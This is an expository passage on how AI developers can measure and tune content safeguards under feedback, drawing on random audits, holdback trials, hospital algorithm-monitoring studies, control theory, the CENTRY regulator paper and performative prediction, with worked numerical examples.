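*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a simple example that a model trained only on accepted cases can be badly wrong about the rest. In lending terms, there are two kinds of applicant, both of which always repay, and the lender accepts only one kind, which makes up 10% of applicants. Its model has a single parameter, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the accepted kind and lowers it for the other. Training on accepted applicants, however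 many there are, pushes the parameter to its maximum, so the model gives the other 90% the highest probability of default it can. Training on all applicants would have set the parameter to its minimum.

An AI developer can learn what some blocked conversations would have led to by letting a random sample of them through. Suppose a filter flags 3,000 conversations in a week, and the developer lets 5% of them, or 150, continue. If 60 of those turn out to be harmful, each represents 20 flagged conversations, so blocking all 3,000 would have prevented an estimated 1,200 harmful conversations, with a standard error of about 120. When the harm is in the answer itself, the developer can instead generate the answer and show it only to reviewers. That doesn't work when the harm depends on what a user, or an AI agent with access to other systems, would have done next.

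### Evidence from hospital monitoring

Hospitals that use algorithms to predict patients' risk face a similar problem, because doctors act on the predictions and change the outcomes. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem with a simulated algorithm that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The algorithm estimates a patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and the clinician decides whether to schedule one.

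The study measures accuracy with predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who are, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who are not. If clinicians follow the algorithm, they tend to choose the less risky option for each patient, so the patients observed under either option have an unusually low risk under that option. Fewer of the predicted readmissions happen, so the observed positive predictive value is too low. More of the other patients stay out of hospital, so the observed negative predictive value is too high.

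Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for deciding whether the algorithm has deteriorated. They considered checking these criteria with data from clinicians who choose treatments freely and with data in which treatments are assigned at random with known probabilities. The criteria require different assumptions.

| Criterion | With randomised treatment | With clinicians' own choices |
|---|---|---|
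| Average predictive values stay above a threshold | Positivity | Positivity, exchangeability and a preliminary study of how clinicians choose |
| Predictive values stay above a threshold in each chosen subgroup | Positivity | Positivity, exchangeability and the same preliminary study |
| Predicted risks are not overconfident in any subgroup | None | Exchangeability |

The first two criteria use weights like those in a random audit, but based on the chance of treatment. The last criterion needs no weights but doesn't produce a familiar measure of accuracy. For every criterion, the monitoring procedure adds up evidence of error as patients arrive and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Feng and colleagues set the limits to keep the probability of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 time points.

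They then made the algorithm less accurate at time 500 in 12 simulated settings. A naive procedure that ignored the clinicians' response was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected all patients, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the algorithm went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that adjusted for the response, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomised data led to faster detection only when the change affected patients who received the less common treatment. When it affected patients who received the more common treatment, ordinary data were better because they contained more of those patients.

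These results show that a fast alarm is poor evidence of a good monitor, since bias can also make a monitor raise an alarm quickly. The results come from simulations that the researchers designed, and they do not show that every naive monitor will fail.

### When ordinary monitoring is enough

Sometimes a hospital can monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't altered. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) explains when this is valid. The hospital has to monitor conditional performance, which is how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same predicted risk. It can't rely on overall accuracy, because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk. It also has to keep the data for updating the algorithm separate from the data for monitoring it.

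One of two other conditions must also hold. Under conditional exchangeability, treated and untreated patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors that influenced the decision, would have had the same outcomes without treatment. Under time-constant selection bias, clinicians may use information that the records lack, but the resulting error must stay the same over time. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a certain score would suffer the outcome if untreated, but only 25% of the patients whom clinicians leave untreated do, because clinicians recognise and treat some of the sicker ones. If the overall rate rises to 40% and the gap remains five points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 35%. The hospital underestimates the overall rate both times but correctly measures the ten-point increase.

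In simulations where the conditions held, the false-alarm rate was too high when the hospital had little initial data and approached the intended 10% as the data grew. Detection was worse when clinicians relied too heavily on the algorithm and treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Few high-risk patients then remained untreated, so the alarm came much later if the deterioration was concentrated among them. When selection bias changed at the same time as the algorithm deteriorated, the power to detect the deterioration dropped by 30% in the worst case.

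Feng and colleagues consider that worst case unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the algorithm got worse. It seems more likely for AI safeguards, because a developer often changes its filter when it suspects that something has gone wrong. The selection of unblocked conversations then changes just when harm may be changing too. Monitoring only unblocked conversations is more defensible while the filter stays fixed and blocks according to a recorded score. Even then, the developer would learn nothing about changes in harm among conversations that score so high that the filter always blocks them.

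The researchers also used past records from 2,434 surgical patients to test their method on an algorithm that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 and estimated that the change began around May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the cause was not clear from the alarm alone.

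### Is it acceptable to withhold a safeguard?

A holdback group exposes some people to harm that the developer believes it could prevent. If a safeguard halves harm in the illustrative service, a 1% holdback leads to about 10 more harmful conversations a week, and a 10% holdback leads to about 100. The victims may never have used the service or agreed to take part. Kireyev raises the same objection to experiments on refusals, which would require a company to answer risky prompts that it would otherwise refuse.

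One reply is that the developer may be wrong about the safeguard. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online. All participants had consented, and a control group did not talk to a chatbot. The trial found no statistically significant difference in any behavioural outcome, including the toxicity of later comments. A company that had introduced the chatbots for everyone might have kept relying on them. This reply is weaker when there is already good evidence that a safeguard works.

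Running a filter in shadow mode avoids singling out a group, but nobody gets the filter's protection during that time. This is easiest to justify for a short period, with the existing safeguards still on.

Delaying a safeguard for a few cases is another compromise. A page about Meta's *integrity holdouts* explains that the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, measures the difference and then enforces the rules. One version of the page gives a maximum delay of 7 days, and the version that Meta updated on March 9, 2026 gives 28 days. A company can remove a post later, but it can't take back dangerous instructions that a chatbot has already given a user, so this kind of delay suits account suspensions better than filters on answers.

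A developer could also limit holdbacks to low-severity categories, such as spam or insults, but the results may not carry over to more serious harm. Kireyev found that a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample that he had enriched with risky prompts. Similarly, a spam filter's effect on spammers may be a poor predictor of a weapons filter's effect on people who want weapons.

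Randomising between two safeguards is often the best option, because every user gets some protection. A developer choosing between safeguards C and D could give each to half of its users and audit both halves. With 500,000 conversations in each half, it would expect about 500 harmful conversations under C and 400 under D. If the audit found them all, that difference would be more than three standard errors. The trial would not measure how much harm either safeguard prevents compared with having no safeguard, but the developer does not need to know that to choose between them.

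For the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, none of these arguments justifies turning off a safeguard that probably works. A developer can still compare two filters or run a new one in shadow mode behind the old one. But it will have to use tests outside the live service to estimate what would happen with no filter, which makes that estimate less certain.

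## Feedback control of a safeguard

A developer can use an estimate of a safeguard's effect to decide roughly how far to tighten it. The estimate will be uncertain and the traffic keeps changing, so the developer usually has to adjust the setting again after seeing the next batch of data. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, calls this kind of work "control". A model with four numbers is enough to show the main ways this feedback loop can fail.

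### A simple loop

Suppose that a filter has a strictness setting u, which the developer can change every week. Let y be the monitored rate, as control engineers usually write it (it was m in the earlier equations). If the rate would be d with the filter off, and each step of strictness lowers it by b, then in week t

y(t) = d − b·u(t)

The developer has a target r for the monitored rate and corrects the setting in proportion to the latest miss:

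u(t+1) = u(t) + k·(y(t) − r)

The developer chooses k. The number b is a fact about the filter and the traffic, and the developer may not know it.

Putting the new setting into the first equation gives next week's rate:

y(t+1) = d − b·u(t) − kb·(y(t) − r) = y(t) − kb·(y(t) − r)

If e(t) = y(t) − r is the error, subtracting r from both sides leaves

e(t+1) = (1 − kb)·e(t)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − kb. The product kb is the loop gain, which is how much one correction moves the monitored rate, relative to the error that triggered the correction. The error shrinks when 1 − kb is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for 0 < kb < 2.

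Suppose a service gets 2,000 flags a week with the filter off, each step of strictness removes 200, and the target is 800, so the right strictness is 6. A developer who starts with the filter off and uses a gain of 0.5 will see errors of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 flags in the first four rounds. A gain of 1 removes the error in one round. A gain of 1.5 overshoots to 600 flags below the target and then 300 above it, but still settles. With a gain above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last until the filter reaches the end of its range.

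A developer who misjudges b will also misjudge the gain. If it believes that b is 200 and picks k to get a gain of 0.8, but b is 500, the actual gain is 2 and the error never shrinks. The developer can also get the sign of b wrong. If tightening adds more false alarms than it removes correct flags, the count rises. The gain is then negative, and the developer tightens further every week as the count climbs.

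The developer also adjusts the safeguard in response to chance variation in the count. If each week's count contains independent noise with variance σ², the corrections carry some of that noise into the next setting and raise the variance of the count to 2σ²/(2 − kb). A gain kb of 1 doubles the variance, so a standard deviation of 46 flags becomes 65. A gain of 0.2 raises the variance by only about 11% but takes ten weeks to remove about 90% of an error.

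### Delayed data

Many data about harm arrive late. If the developer has to use the previous week's rate, the correction becomes u(t+1) = u(t) + k·(y(t−1) − r), and the error follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − kb·e(t−1)

To see when this error shrinks, look for solutions in which each week's error is z times the last. They must satisfy

z² − z + kb = 0

If kb is positive and no more than 1/4, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the error fades smoothly. If kb is larger, the solutions are complex numbers of size √kb. The error then swings above and below the target, and the swings change by a factor of √kb per round, so they shrink only if kb is less than 1. One round of delay therefore halves the stable range, from 0 < kb < 2 to 0 < kb < 1.

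A gain of 1.2 lies between the two limits. Suppose an otherwise steady service suddenly gets 100 too many flags (the numbers are again invented).

| Week | Error without delay | Error with one round of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | −20 |
| 3 | −1 | −140 |
| 4 | 0 | −116 |
| 5 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 0 | 191 |
| 7 | 0 | 129 |
| 8 | 0 | −101 |
| 9 | 0 | −255 |

With the delay, the developer responds in week 2 to the excess from week 0, and the response more than removes it. In week 3 the developer responds to the excess from week 1, even though it is already gone. The swings grow by about 10% a round, and a developer who did not suspect the delay might blame them on a series of attacks.

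Longer delays lower the limit on the gain further, to about 0.62 with two rounds of delay and about 0.35 with four. A developer whose reports take ten days and who changes its filter every week is already in this range. It can make smaller corrections, or it can wait for the data on one change before making the next, which restores the limit of 2. Waiting need not be slower. In the table, a correction every two weeks with the same gain would have brought the error down to 20 flags after one change. A severe incident may still justify an immediate pause, because a pause doesn't need fine-tuning.

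### When recall falls

A stable loop brings the monitored rate to its target, but that fixes the true harm rate only if the monitor's errors stay the same. If we ignore false alarms, the monitored rate is s × h, and the loop stops changing the filter when s × h = r. It therefore settles at

h = r/s

In the example, the target of 800 flags is 0.08% of one million conversations. At 80% recall, the true harm rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful conversations a week. If recall falls to 40%, the same target corresponds to a true harm rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 harmful conversations a week.

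The loop itself causes this increase. When recall halves, the count first drops from 800 to 400 while harm stays the same. The developer sees a count well below the target and loosens the filter, perhaps to stop refusing innocent requests. Each step of strictness prevents 250 harmful conversations, which removed 200 flags at 80% recall but removes only 100 at 40%. The count therefore returns to 800 only when strictness has fallen from 6 to 2, and by then harm has doubled. Unlike Safeguard B in the earlier comparison, which only hid existing harm, this loop adds new harm while returning the count to its target.

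A developer could stop the filter from loosening automatically. Harm would then stay at 1,000 conversations, but every chance rise in flags would tighten the filter permanently, and after some months it might refuse many harmless requests. A better rule is to audit recall before loosening the filter. If the audit finds that recall is 40%, the developer should lower the target to 400 flags.

False alarms cause the opposite error, making the filter stricter than intended. With a false-alarm rate of f, the loop settles at h = (r − f)/(s − f), which falls as f rises. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.08% of harmless conversations, those flags alone would be enough to reach the target, and the developer would keep tightening until no harm remained or the filter could get no stricter.

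### Friedman's thermostat

When a feedback loop works well, it is hard to see that the safeguard does anything, even with an accurate monitor. The usual image for this problem is a thermostat, which comes from the economist Milton Friedman's conversation with John Taylor in *An Interview with Milton Friedman* (2001). Using charts of US money growth and output from 1960 to 1999, Friedman thought that the relation between the two had broken down in the early 1990s, just when output became much steadier. It looked to him as if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had managed "to install a good thermostat instead of a bad one".

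Friedman said this baffled him because he could not see what the central bank had learned, and he allowed that the steadier figures might be a statistical artifact. Taylor dated the change to the early 1980s instead. The charts show why a vanished correlation is weak evidence that an effect has vanished, but given these uncertainties, they don't prove that better control hid the effect of money.

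Suppose, for example, that a thermostat holds a house at 20 degrees and that each unit of fuel raises the indoor temperature by 2 degrees. On days when it is 10, 4 and 0 degrees outside, the furnace burns 5, 8 and 10 units. Fuel use doubles while the indoor temperature stays the same, so the two have no correlation. Someone who saw only those two measurements might conclude that the furnace was useless and turn it off.

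The same can happen with a filter. If the service would get 1,600, 2,000 or 2,400 flags a week without a filter, depending on the attacks, a perfect feedback loop will set strictness to 4, 6 or 8 respectively, and the count will be 800 every week. When control is imperfect, the data can be even more misleading, because the developer is strictest in the worst weeks. Strictness and flags then rise together, so the filter appears to cause harm.

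A thermometer outside the house would solve the puzzle, because an observer could then see that the furnace burns three more units when the outdoor temperature falls by 6 degrees. The equivalent for a filter is a measure of attempted misuse that the filter cannot affect. Such a measure is hard to find, because users may stop trying once they learn that a filter is strict, and a classifier that counts attempts also misses some of them.

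### Two explanations for the same data

A slightly richer model shows exactly what the developer cannot learn. Let y now be the distance of the monitored rate from its target, and let u count loosening as positive and tightening as negative. Suppose that

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

Here a is the share of this week's excess that would remain next week if the developer did nothing, and b is the effect of the safeguard. The developer tightens in proportion to the excess, so u(t) = −K·y(t). Substituting this gives

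y(t+1) = (a − bK)·y(t) + noise

Only the combination a − bK affects the data. With K = 1, the pairs (a, b) = (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2) both give 0.4, as does any other pair in which a exceeds b by 0.4. With the first pair, spikes in harm last and the safeguard is strong, while with the second, spikes mostly fade by themselves and the safeguard is weak.

| Share of an excess left after one week | a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.2 |
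|---|---|---|
| Developer responds with K = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Developer does not respond (K = 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Developer responds with K = 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

If the developer keeps K at 1, an excess of 100 flags falls to about 6 in three weeks under either explanation. If the developer stops responding, 73 of those flags remain under the first explanation and 22 under the second. The developer could not learn which to expect even from a decade of data collected with K = 1. Responding more strongly is also risky. Setting K to 4 is safe under the second explanation, where the excess is multiplied by −0.2 each week, but under the first the multiplier is −1.1 and the swings grow.

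b is not identifiable, because u is always an exact multiple of y and no regression can separate their effects. The problem depends on how exactly the developer follows its rule. If it responds a week late, the equation becomes y(t+1) = a·y(t) − bK·y(t−1) + noise, and the data then determine a and b separately. A delay therefore makes the effects easier to separate, although it also makes the loop harder to stabilise. This works only if, apart from the safeguard's effect, harm does not depend directly on its level two weeks earlier. A cycle in attackers' behaviour could create such a dependence and look just like the effect of the safeguard.

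### Varying the safeguard on purpose

The developer can solve the problem by adding variation that does not respond to the monitored rate, which engineers call excitation. The rule becomes u(t) = −K·y(t) + v(t), where the developer picks v(t) at random, and the data follow

y(t+1) = (a − bK)·y(t) + b·v(t) + noise

Since v is independent of the current rate, the rate's response to v gives an estimate of b. For example, u can be measured so that K = 1 means one unit of tightening for every excess flag, and a coin toss can add or subtract 100 units each week. With noise of 46 flags, the standard error of the estimate after n weeks is about 46/(100√n). After 21 weeks it is 0.1, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.5 from one of 0.2 fairly well. The coin toss also adds a swing of up to 50 flags a week, about as large as the noise.

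Half of those coin tosses loosen the safeguard. For more serious harms, the developer could toss between its usual setting and a stricter one, which causes some extra refusals but never gives users less protection than the rule prescribes. A holdback group also provides excitation, and it can produce results much sooner because it varies the safeguard across accounts within one week.

The second remedy is to use two different values of K. In the table, K = 1 leaves 0.4 of an excess and K = 2 leaves −0.1 if the first explanation is right. The developer then has two equations, a − b = 0.4 and a − 2b = −0.1, which give a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. This method needs no random shocks, but it is slow. Reaching the same standard error of 0.1 would take about 180 weeks at each value, compared with 21 weeks of coin tosses. The developer should also fix the date of the switch in advance. The method requires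 a and b to stay the same across the switch, which is doubtful if users notice the new policy and adapt to it.

Either kind of variation has to continue. Engineers speak of persistent excitation when, over every sufficiently long stretch of time, the settings vary in enough independent ways to determine all the unknown numbers. In this model, the quantity

Σy² × Σu² − (Σyu)²

divided by the square of the number of weeks must stay clearly above zero. It is exactly zero when u = −K·y. An experiment in the first month may satisfy the condition for that month, but it cannot detect that b has changed by the sixth.

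Excitation measures only the effect on the monitored rate, as does a holdback trial that relies on the monitor, so the developer still has to audit some conversations at each setting.

### Controlling and learning at the same time

The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum studied this conflict in *Dual Control Theory* (1960). A controller has to both direct a system and investigate it, and the best action for one purpose is often not the best for the other. An ideal dual controller would calculate, for every possible setting, what it might learn from the next reading and how it would use that knowledge later. This calculation quickly becomes too large to do, so engineers normally use approximations, such as varying the setting more while b is uncertain and less once they know it well.

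The value of learning depends on how long the developer can use what it learns. A test in the first week of a year-long deployment can improve the 51 weekly decisions that follow, and that number falls to zero by the last week. A new model version may have a different b, so a developer that replaces its model every two months has less time to benefit than one that keeps it for a year.

The developer may never learn enough from ordinary operation alone. In *Iterated Least Squares in Multiperiod Control* (1982), Lai and Robbins studied a controller that repeatedly fits a straight line to all its past data and chooses the setting that the line predicts will hit the target. They showed that, with positive probability, the setting gets stuck at an end of its permitted range and the controller never learns the correct line. Economists and statisticians call this incomplete learning.

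An invented example shows how a developer could get stuck. The true relation is still 2,000 flags minus 200 for each step of strictness, the target is 800, and company policy forbids a strictness below 4. In the first week the strictness is 5, which should give 1,000 flags, but a news story pushes the count to 1,300. In the second week the developer tries 4 and gets the expected 1,200. The developer fits a line through these two points and estimates that each step of strictness adds 100 flags. It therefore chooses the loosest filter the policy allows and stays at 4.

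The count then averages 1,200 a week, as the mistaken line predicts. More data at strictness 4 make the estimate of that average more precise but don't improve the estimate of the slope, which still depends on the one unusual week. The service stays 50% above its target, although two more steps of strictness would have been enough to meet it. A single week at strictness 6 would probably have corrected the mistake.

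Sometimes the error does no immediate damage. Suppose another developer believes the count is 1,400 minus 100 for each step of strictness. It chooses strictness 6, predicts 800 flags and gets 800, because its mistaken formula happens to give the correct count at that setting. It will keep this setting, which is right, but it underestimates the filter's effect by half. If attacks later add 200 flags, it will tighten by two steps when one was enough. A long run of accurate predictions at one setting is therefore poor evidence that a developer can predict what a different setting would do.

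### Brainard's rule

The economist William Brainard asked how far a policymaker should correct an error when the effect of the correction is uncertain. His answer, in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), was usually to correct less than fully. Suppose that the monitored rate is e above its target and that tightening by u lowers it by βu, where β has mean b and standard deviation σ. The expected squared error after the correction is

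(e − bu)² + σ²u²

The first part is the error that the developer expects to leave behind, and the second is the risk it adds by acting. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = b·e / (b² + σ²)

With a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the cautious correction is e/1.25, or 80% of the full correction. Its expected squared error is 0.20e², compared with 0.25e² for the full correction.

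Brainard's rule calls for less than the full correction only when the developer is uncertain about β, the safeguard's effect. If the developer knows β but is unsure how many attacks will come next week, it should still make the full correction, because the size of the correction doesn't change that uncertainty. The rule also treats a rate above the target as just as bad as a rate equally far below it. This might suit spam, but for help with weapons most people would rather refuse too much than too little, so the developer should tighten the safeguard further than the rule suggests.

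The calculation covers one round, so it ignores delay. If the developer corrects 80% of every error using data that are one round late, the loop is unstable whenever the true effect is above 1.25. If the effect is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the chance of instability is about 31%. A developer with late data and an uncertain estimate of the safeguard's effect should therefore correct considerably less than 80% of each error, or wait for the data.

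One objection to caution is that it slows learning. A larger correction moves the monitored rate further, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise. Information about β grows with the square of the correction, so an 80% correction provides 64% as much information as a full one. A developer that is cautious because it is uncertain may stay uncertain for longer, which gives it a reason to remain cautious.

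The loss of information in a single round can be small, however. Suppose the excess is 100 flags and each count has noise of 46. The developer's uncertainty about β would fall from 0.5 to about 0.40 after a full correction and to about 0.43 after a cautious one. The larger problem is that both kinds of correction shrink as the rate approaches its target, so both soon stop providing information. The developer can avoid most of the conflict by following Brainard's rule on average and adding small random variations around it. It can then decide separately how much extra variation to accept in order to learn.

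### CENTRY and automatic regulation

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a regulator that would do all of this automatically. It monitors an AI system's inputs and outputs, without access to its internals, and estimates the risk from the datasets, the hardware and the model. It rates each source between 0 and 1 and acts when a rating crosses that source's threshold, for instance by blocking an unreliable data source, limiting computing power or switching to a safer model. The regulator then predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens and updates its own model and policy.

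The paper contains 28 theorems with explicit assumptions. One guarantees, with a chosen probability, that all three true risks will stay within their budgets over a fixed number of steps. It requires the regulator's estimated probabilities of exceeding a budget to be accurate to within a known margin, and it requires actions that keep those estimates low enough.

These requirements are hard to meet. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any violation over ten steps. Dividing this equally among three sources and ten steps leaves about 0.17% for each source at each step, and that has to include the calibration margin. Even if trials were independent and their outcomes visible, the developer would need about 1,800 without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low. The true risks in CENTRY are hidden, so a developer would first need some other way to recognise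 a violation.

Another theorem covers the long run. It assumes that the expected sum of squares of the ratings' excesses over their thresholds shrinks by a fixed fraction each step, apart from a bounded error. In the simple loop without delay or noise, the squared error shrinks this way exactly when 0 < kb < 2. The theorem therefore assumes a condition that the developer of a real loop would have to establish by learning the gain. Banerjee and Raju call this condition strong and say that learning alone will not ensure it.

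The long-run result is also about ratings, which can stay on target while the true risk is too high, just as a flag count can stay on target while recall falls. A further theorem shows that the probability of a true risk exceeding its budget is at most the probability that the rating is too high plus the probability that the risk is too high while the rating looks acceptable. The second term is the rate of dangerous misses, which good control of the ratings does not reduce. This may be the most useful of the guarantees in practice, because an independent audit could estimate that rate.

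The theorem on risk reduction assumes that an action by the regulator works with at least a certain probability, lowers risk by at least a certain amount when it works, and allows only limited growth in risk when it fails. If success lowers the expected risk by 2 units and failure lets each of the three risks grow by up to 1, the theorem guarantees an expected reduction only when actions succeed more than 60% of the time. Banerjee and Raju call these conditions "empirical causal properties of the deployment" and say that good prediction does not imply them. Their bound on the time to detect a lasting change makes the even less realistic assumption that the regulator knows the new drift in risk from the moment it begins.

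In the paper's worked example, an AI assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review is needed, without citing a source. The regulator had predicted only a 4% chance of such an overconfident answer, so it flags the exchange as surprising. It rates dataset risk at 0.977, far above the threshold of 0.3, and the other two risks below 0.04. It then disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The predicted dataset risk falls to about 0.02.

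Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanics and did not fit them to data. The drop to 0.02 follows from an assumed equation in which the intervention shifts the hidden risk state by −0.55. With a shift of −0.2, the same calculation gives a rating of about 0.40, and the intervention would not have been enough. The example has no equation for leaving the sources alone, so it can't separate the intervention's effect from a fall that would have happened anyway. It shows how the parts of CENTRY fit together but provides no evidence that the system would work on real traffic. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally on large-scale AI systems.

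The paper's theorem on telling apart the effects of data, hardware and model requires each hidden state to leave a distinguishable trace in what the regulator observes. That condition can fail when the sources produce similar behaviour, and the paper does not claim that their effects are "uniquely identifiable from behavior alone". For instance, an overconfident answer about medicines could come from a bad document or from a model that ignores good ones. If the model were at fault but the regulator blamed the documents, it would restrict them and leave the model as it was.

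Even correct attribution would not show how well each action works. CENTRY chooses its action as a fixed function of the current ratings, and it updates that function using the same data. It also alternates between fitting a model and choosing the best policy under that model, the pattern that led to incomplete learning in Lai and Robbins's simpler setting. The paper proposes validating the system through controlled changes to individual components and comparisons with no regulation, which would supply some of the variation needed to measure how well each action works.

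A developer could also have the regulator choose some of its responses at random. In the medicines example, the regulator disables the unreliable source when the rating is between 0.3 and 0.9, and also requires two sources to agree when the rating is higher. Choosing randomly between these two responses when the rating is close to 0.9 would add little risk, because both disable the unreliable source. The developer could then measure the effect of requiring agreement, but would need a separate test to measure the effect of disabling the source.

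## Retraining on data that the last safeguard shaped

Many safeguards rely on a model that predicts risk, and a developer can retrain that model on recent traffic. But the old model's decisions have changed that traffic. The new model can therefore fit its training data well and still be wrong about what happens after deployment.

Suppose a service applies an extra safeguard to any category of conversation whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. Suppose also that in one category, 40% of conversations end in harm without the safeguard and 20% with it. Every round, the developer refits the risk model to the latest outcomes.

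| Round | Predicted risk | Extra safeguard | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | Off | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | On | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | Off | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | On | 20% |

The safeguard works in round 2, so the refitted model predicts a low risk and the developer turns the safeguard off. Harm returns, the next model predicts a high risk, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Harm averages 30%, although leaving the safeguard on would keep it at 20%. Collecting more conversations in each round would not help.

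The model estimates the risk under whatever safeguard was in place, but the developer needs to know the risk without the safeguard. If the developer records when the safeguard was on, rounds 1 and 2 show the risk with and without it, provided that nothing else changed between them. The developer can then leave the safeguard on, but the 40% figure will slowly go out of date, so a small holdback group is still useful.

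### Risk models in hospitals

Hospitals run the same risk if they retrain a model on data from patients whose treatment the model influenced. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite work by Liley and colleagues showing that naive updating can make a model less accurate when its predictions affect outcomes. This is a particular concern in healthcare, where even an accurate model can have unwanted effects.

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die whatever doctors do, they may give the patient palliative care instead of a treatment that would have worked. The patient then dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. Adam and colleagues found that when people rely too heavily on a model's predictions, its false-positive rate rises if it is later retrained on those cases.

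Either problem could affect an AI safeguard. In the opening example, the prediction is self-defeating because predicting high harm leads to low harm. A filter would be self-confirming if the developer labelled every blocked conversation as harmful, because each wrongly blocked conversation would become a training example of harm.

### Performative prediction

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyzes mathematically what happens when someone keeps retraining a model that makes such predictions. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ.

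Training chooses parameters that minimise a loss, which measures prediction error. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model with parameters θ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θ), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys again. A stable point is a setting of the parameters that retraining leaves unchanged because it is already optimal for the data it produces. A performative optimum is the setting with the lowest loss when each setting is evaluated on the data it would produce if deployed.

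A stable point doesn't always exist. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why with an argument that economists made in 1954. The argument uses a graph with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A prediction comes true where the graph meets the diagonal. If the graph is continuous from the left edge of the square to the right edge, it has to meet the diagonal. In the opening example, the outcome jumps from 40% to 20% when the prediction passes 30%, so the graph never meets the diagonal.

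The developer could remove the jump by applying the safeguard to a random share of conversations, with the share increasing as predicted risk rises. If the share rises evenly from none at a predicted risk of 10% to all at 50%, predictions that start at 40% move to 25%, 32.5% and 28.75%, and eventually settle at 30%. If the share instead rises from none at 20% to all at 40%, a stable point still exists at 30%, but predictions that start at 40% keep alternating between 40% and 20%. Continuity guarantees that a stable point exists, but retraining may not reach it if the outcome responds too strongly to the prediction.

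Even when the predictions settle, the harm rate is 30% because only half the conversations get the safeguard. The developer has a stable model, but the service is less safe than it could be.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
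- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the loss's gradient, its slope with respect to the parameters, can change when the data or the parameters change.

To see why this works, suppose two models are d apart and each is retrained on the data it produces. The two datasets differ by at most εd, so their gradients at any setting differ by at most βεd. The gradient for the second dataset is zero at the second model's new setting, so the gradient for the first dataset is at most βεd there. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, that gradient is also at least γ times the distance between the two new settings. The new settings are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart.

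If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the two models closer together. If one of them is the stable point, which retraining doesn't move, the other must approach it. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

All of the conditions matter. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is convex but has no curvature, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that replacing full retraining with small gradient steps does not remove the limit. If ε is at least γ/β, some cases fail to converge whatever the step sizes.

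A system beyond the theorem's limit won't necessarily fail. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model on about 18,000 loan records while applicants altered three of their ten recorded features to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Only the run with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The loan records were real, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants responded, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly people respond to an actual model.

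The condition would be hard to check for an AI safeguard, because the developer would have to know how far the data could shift after any change to the model, including untried ones. The loss of a large neural network also isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem would not cover retraining such a network even if users barely responded to the changes.

### Low prediction error is not low harm

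Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal points differ. Each case belongs to one of two groups, X = 1 or X = −1. The model predicts that the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the actual probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX

μ is how far each group's probability would be from 1/2 if predictions had no effect, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Retraining on the outcomes changes θ to μ + εθ. The stable point, where retraining leaves θ unchanged, is θ = μ/(1 − ε).

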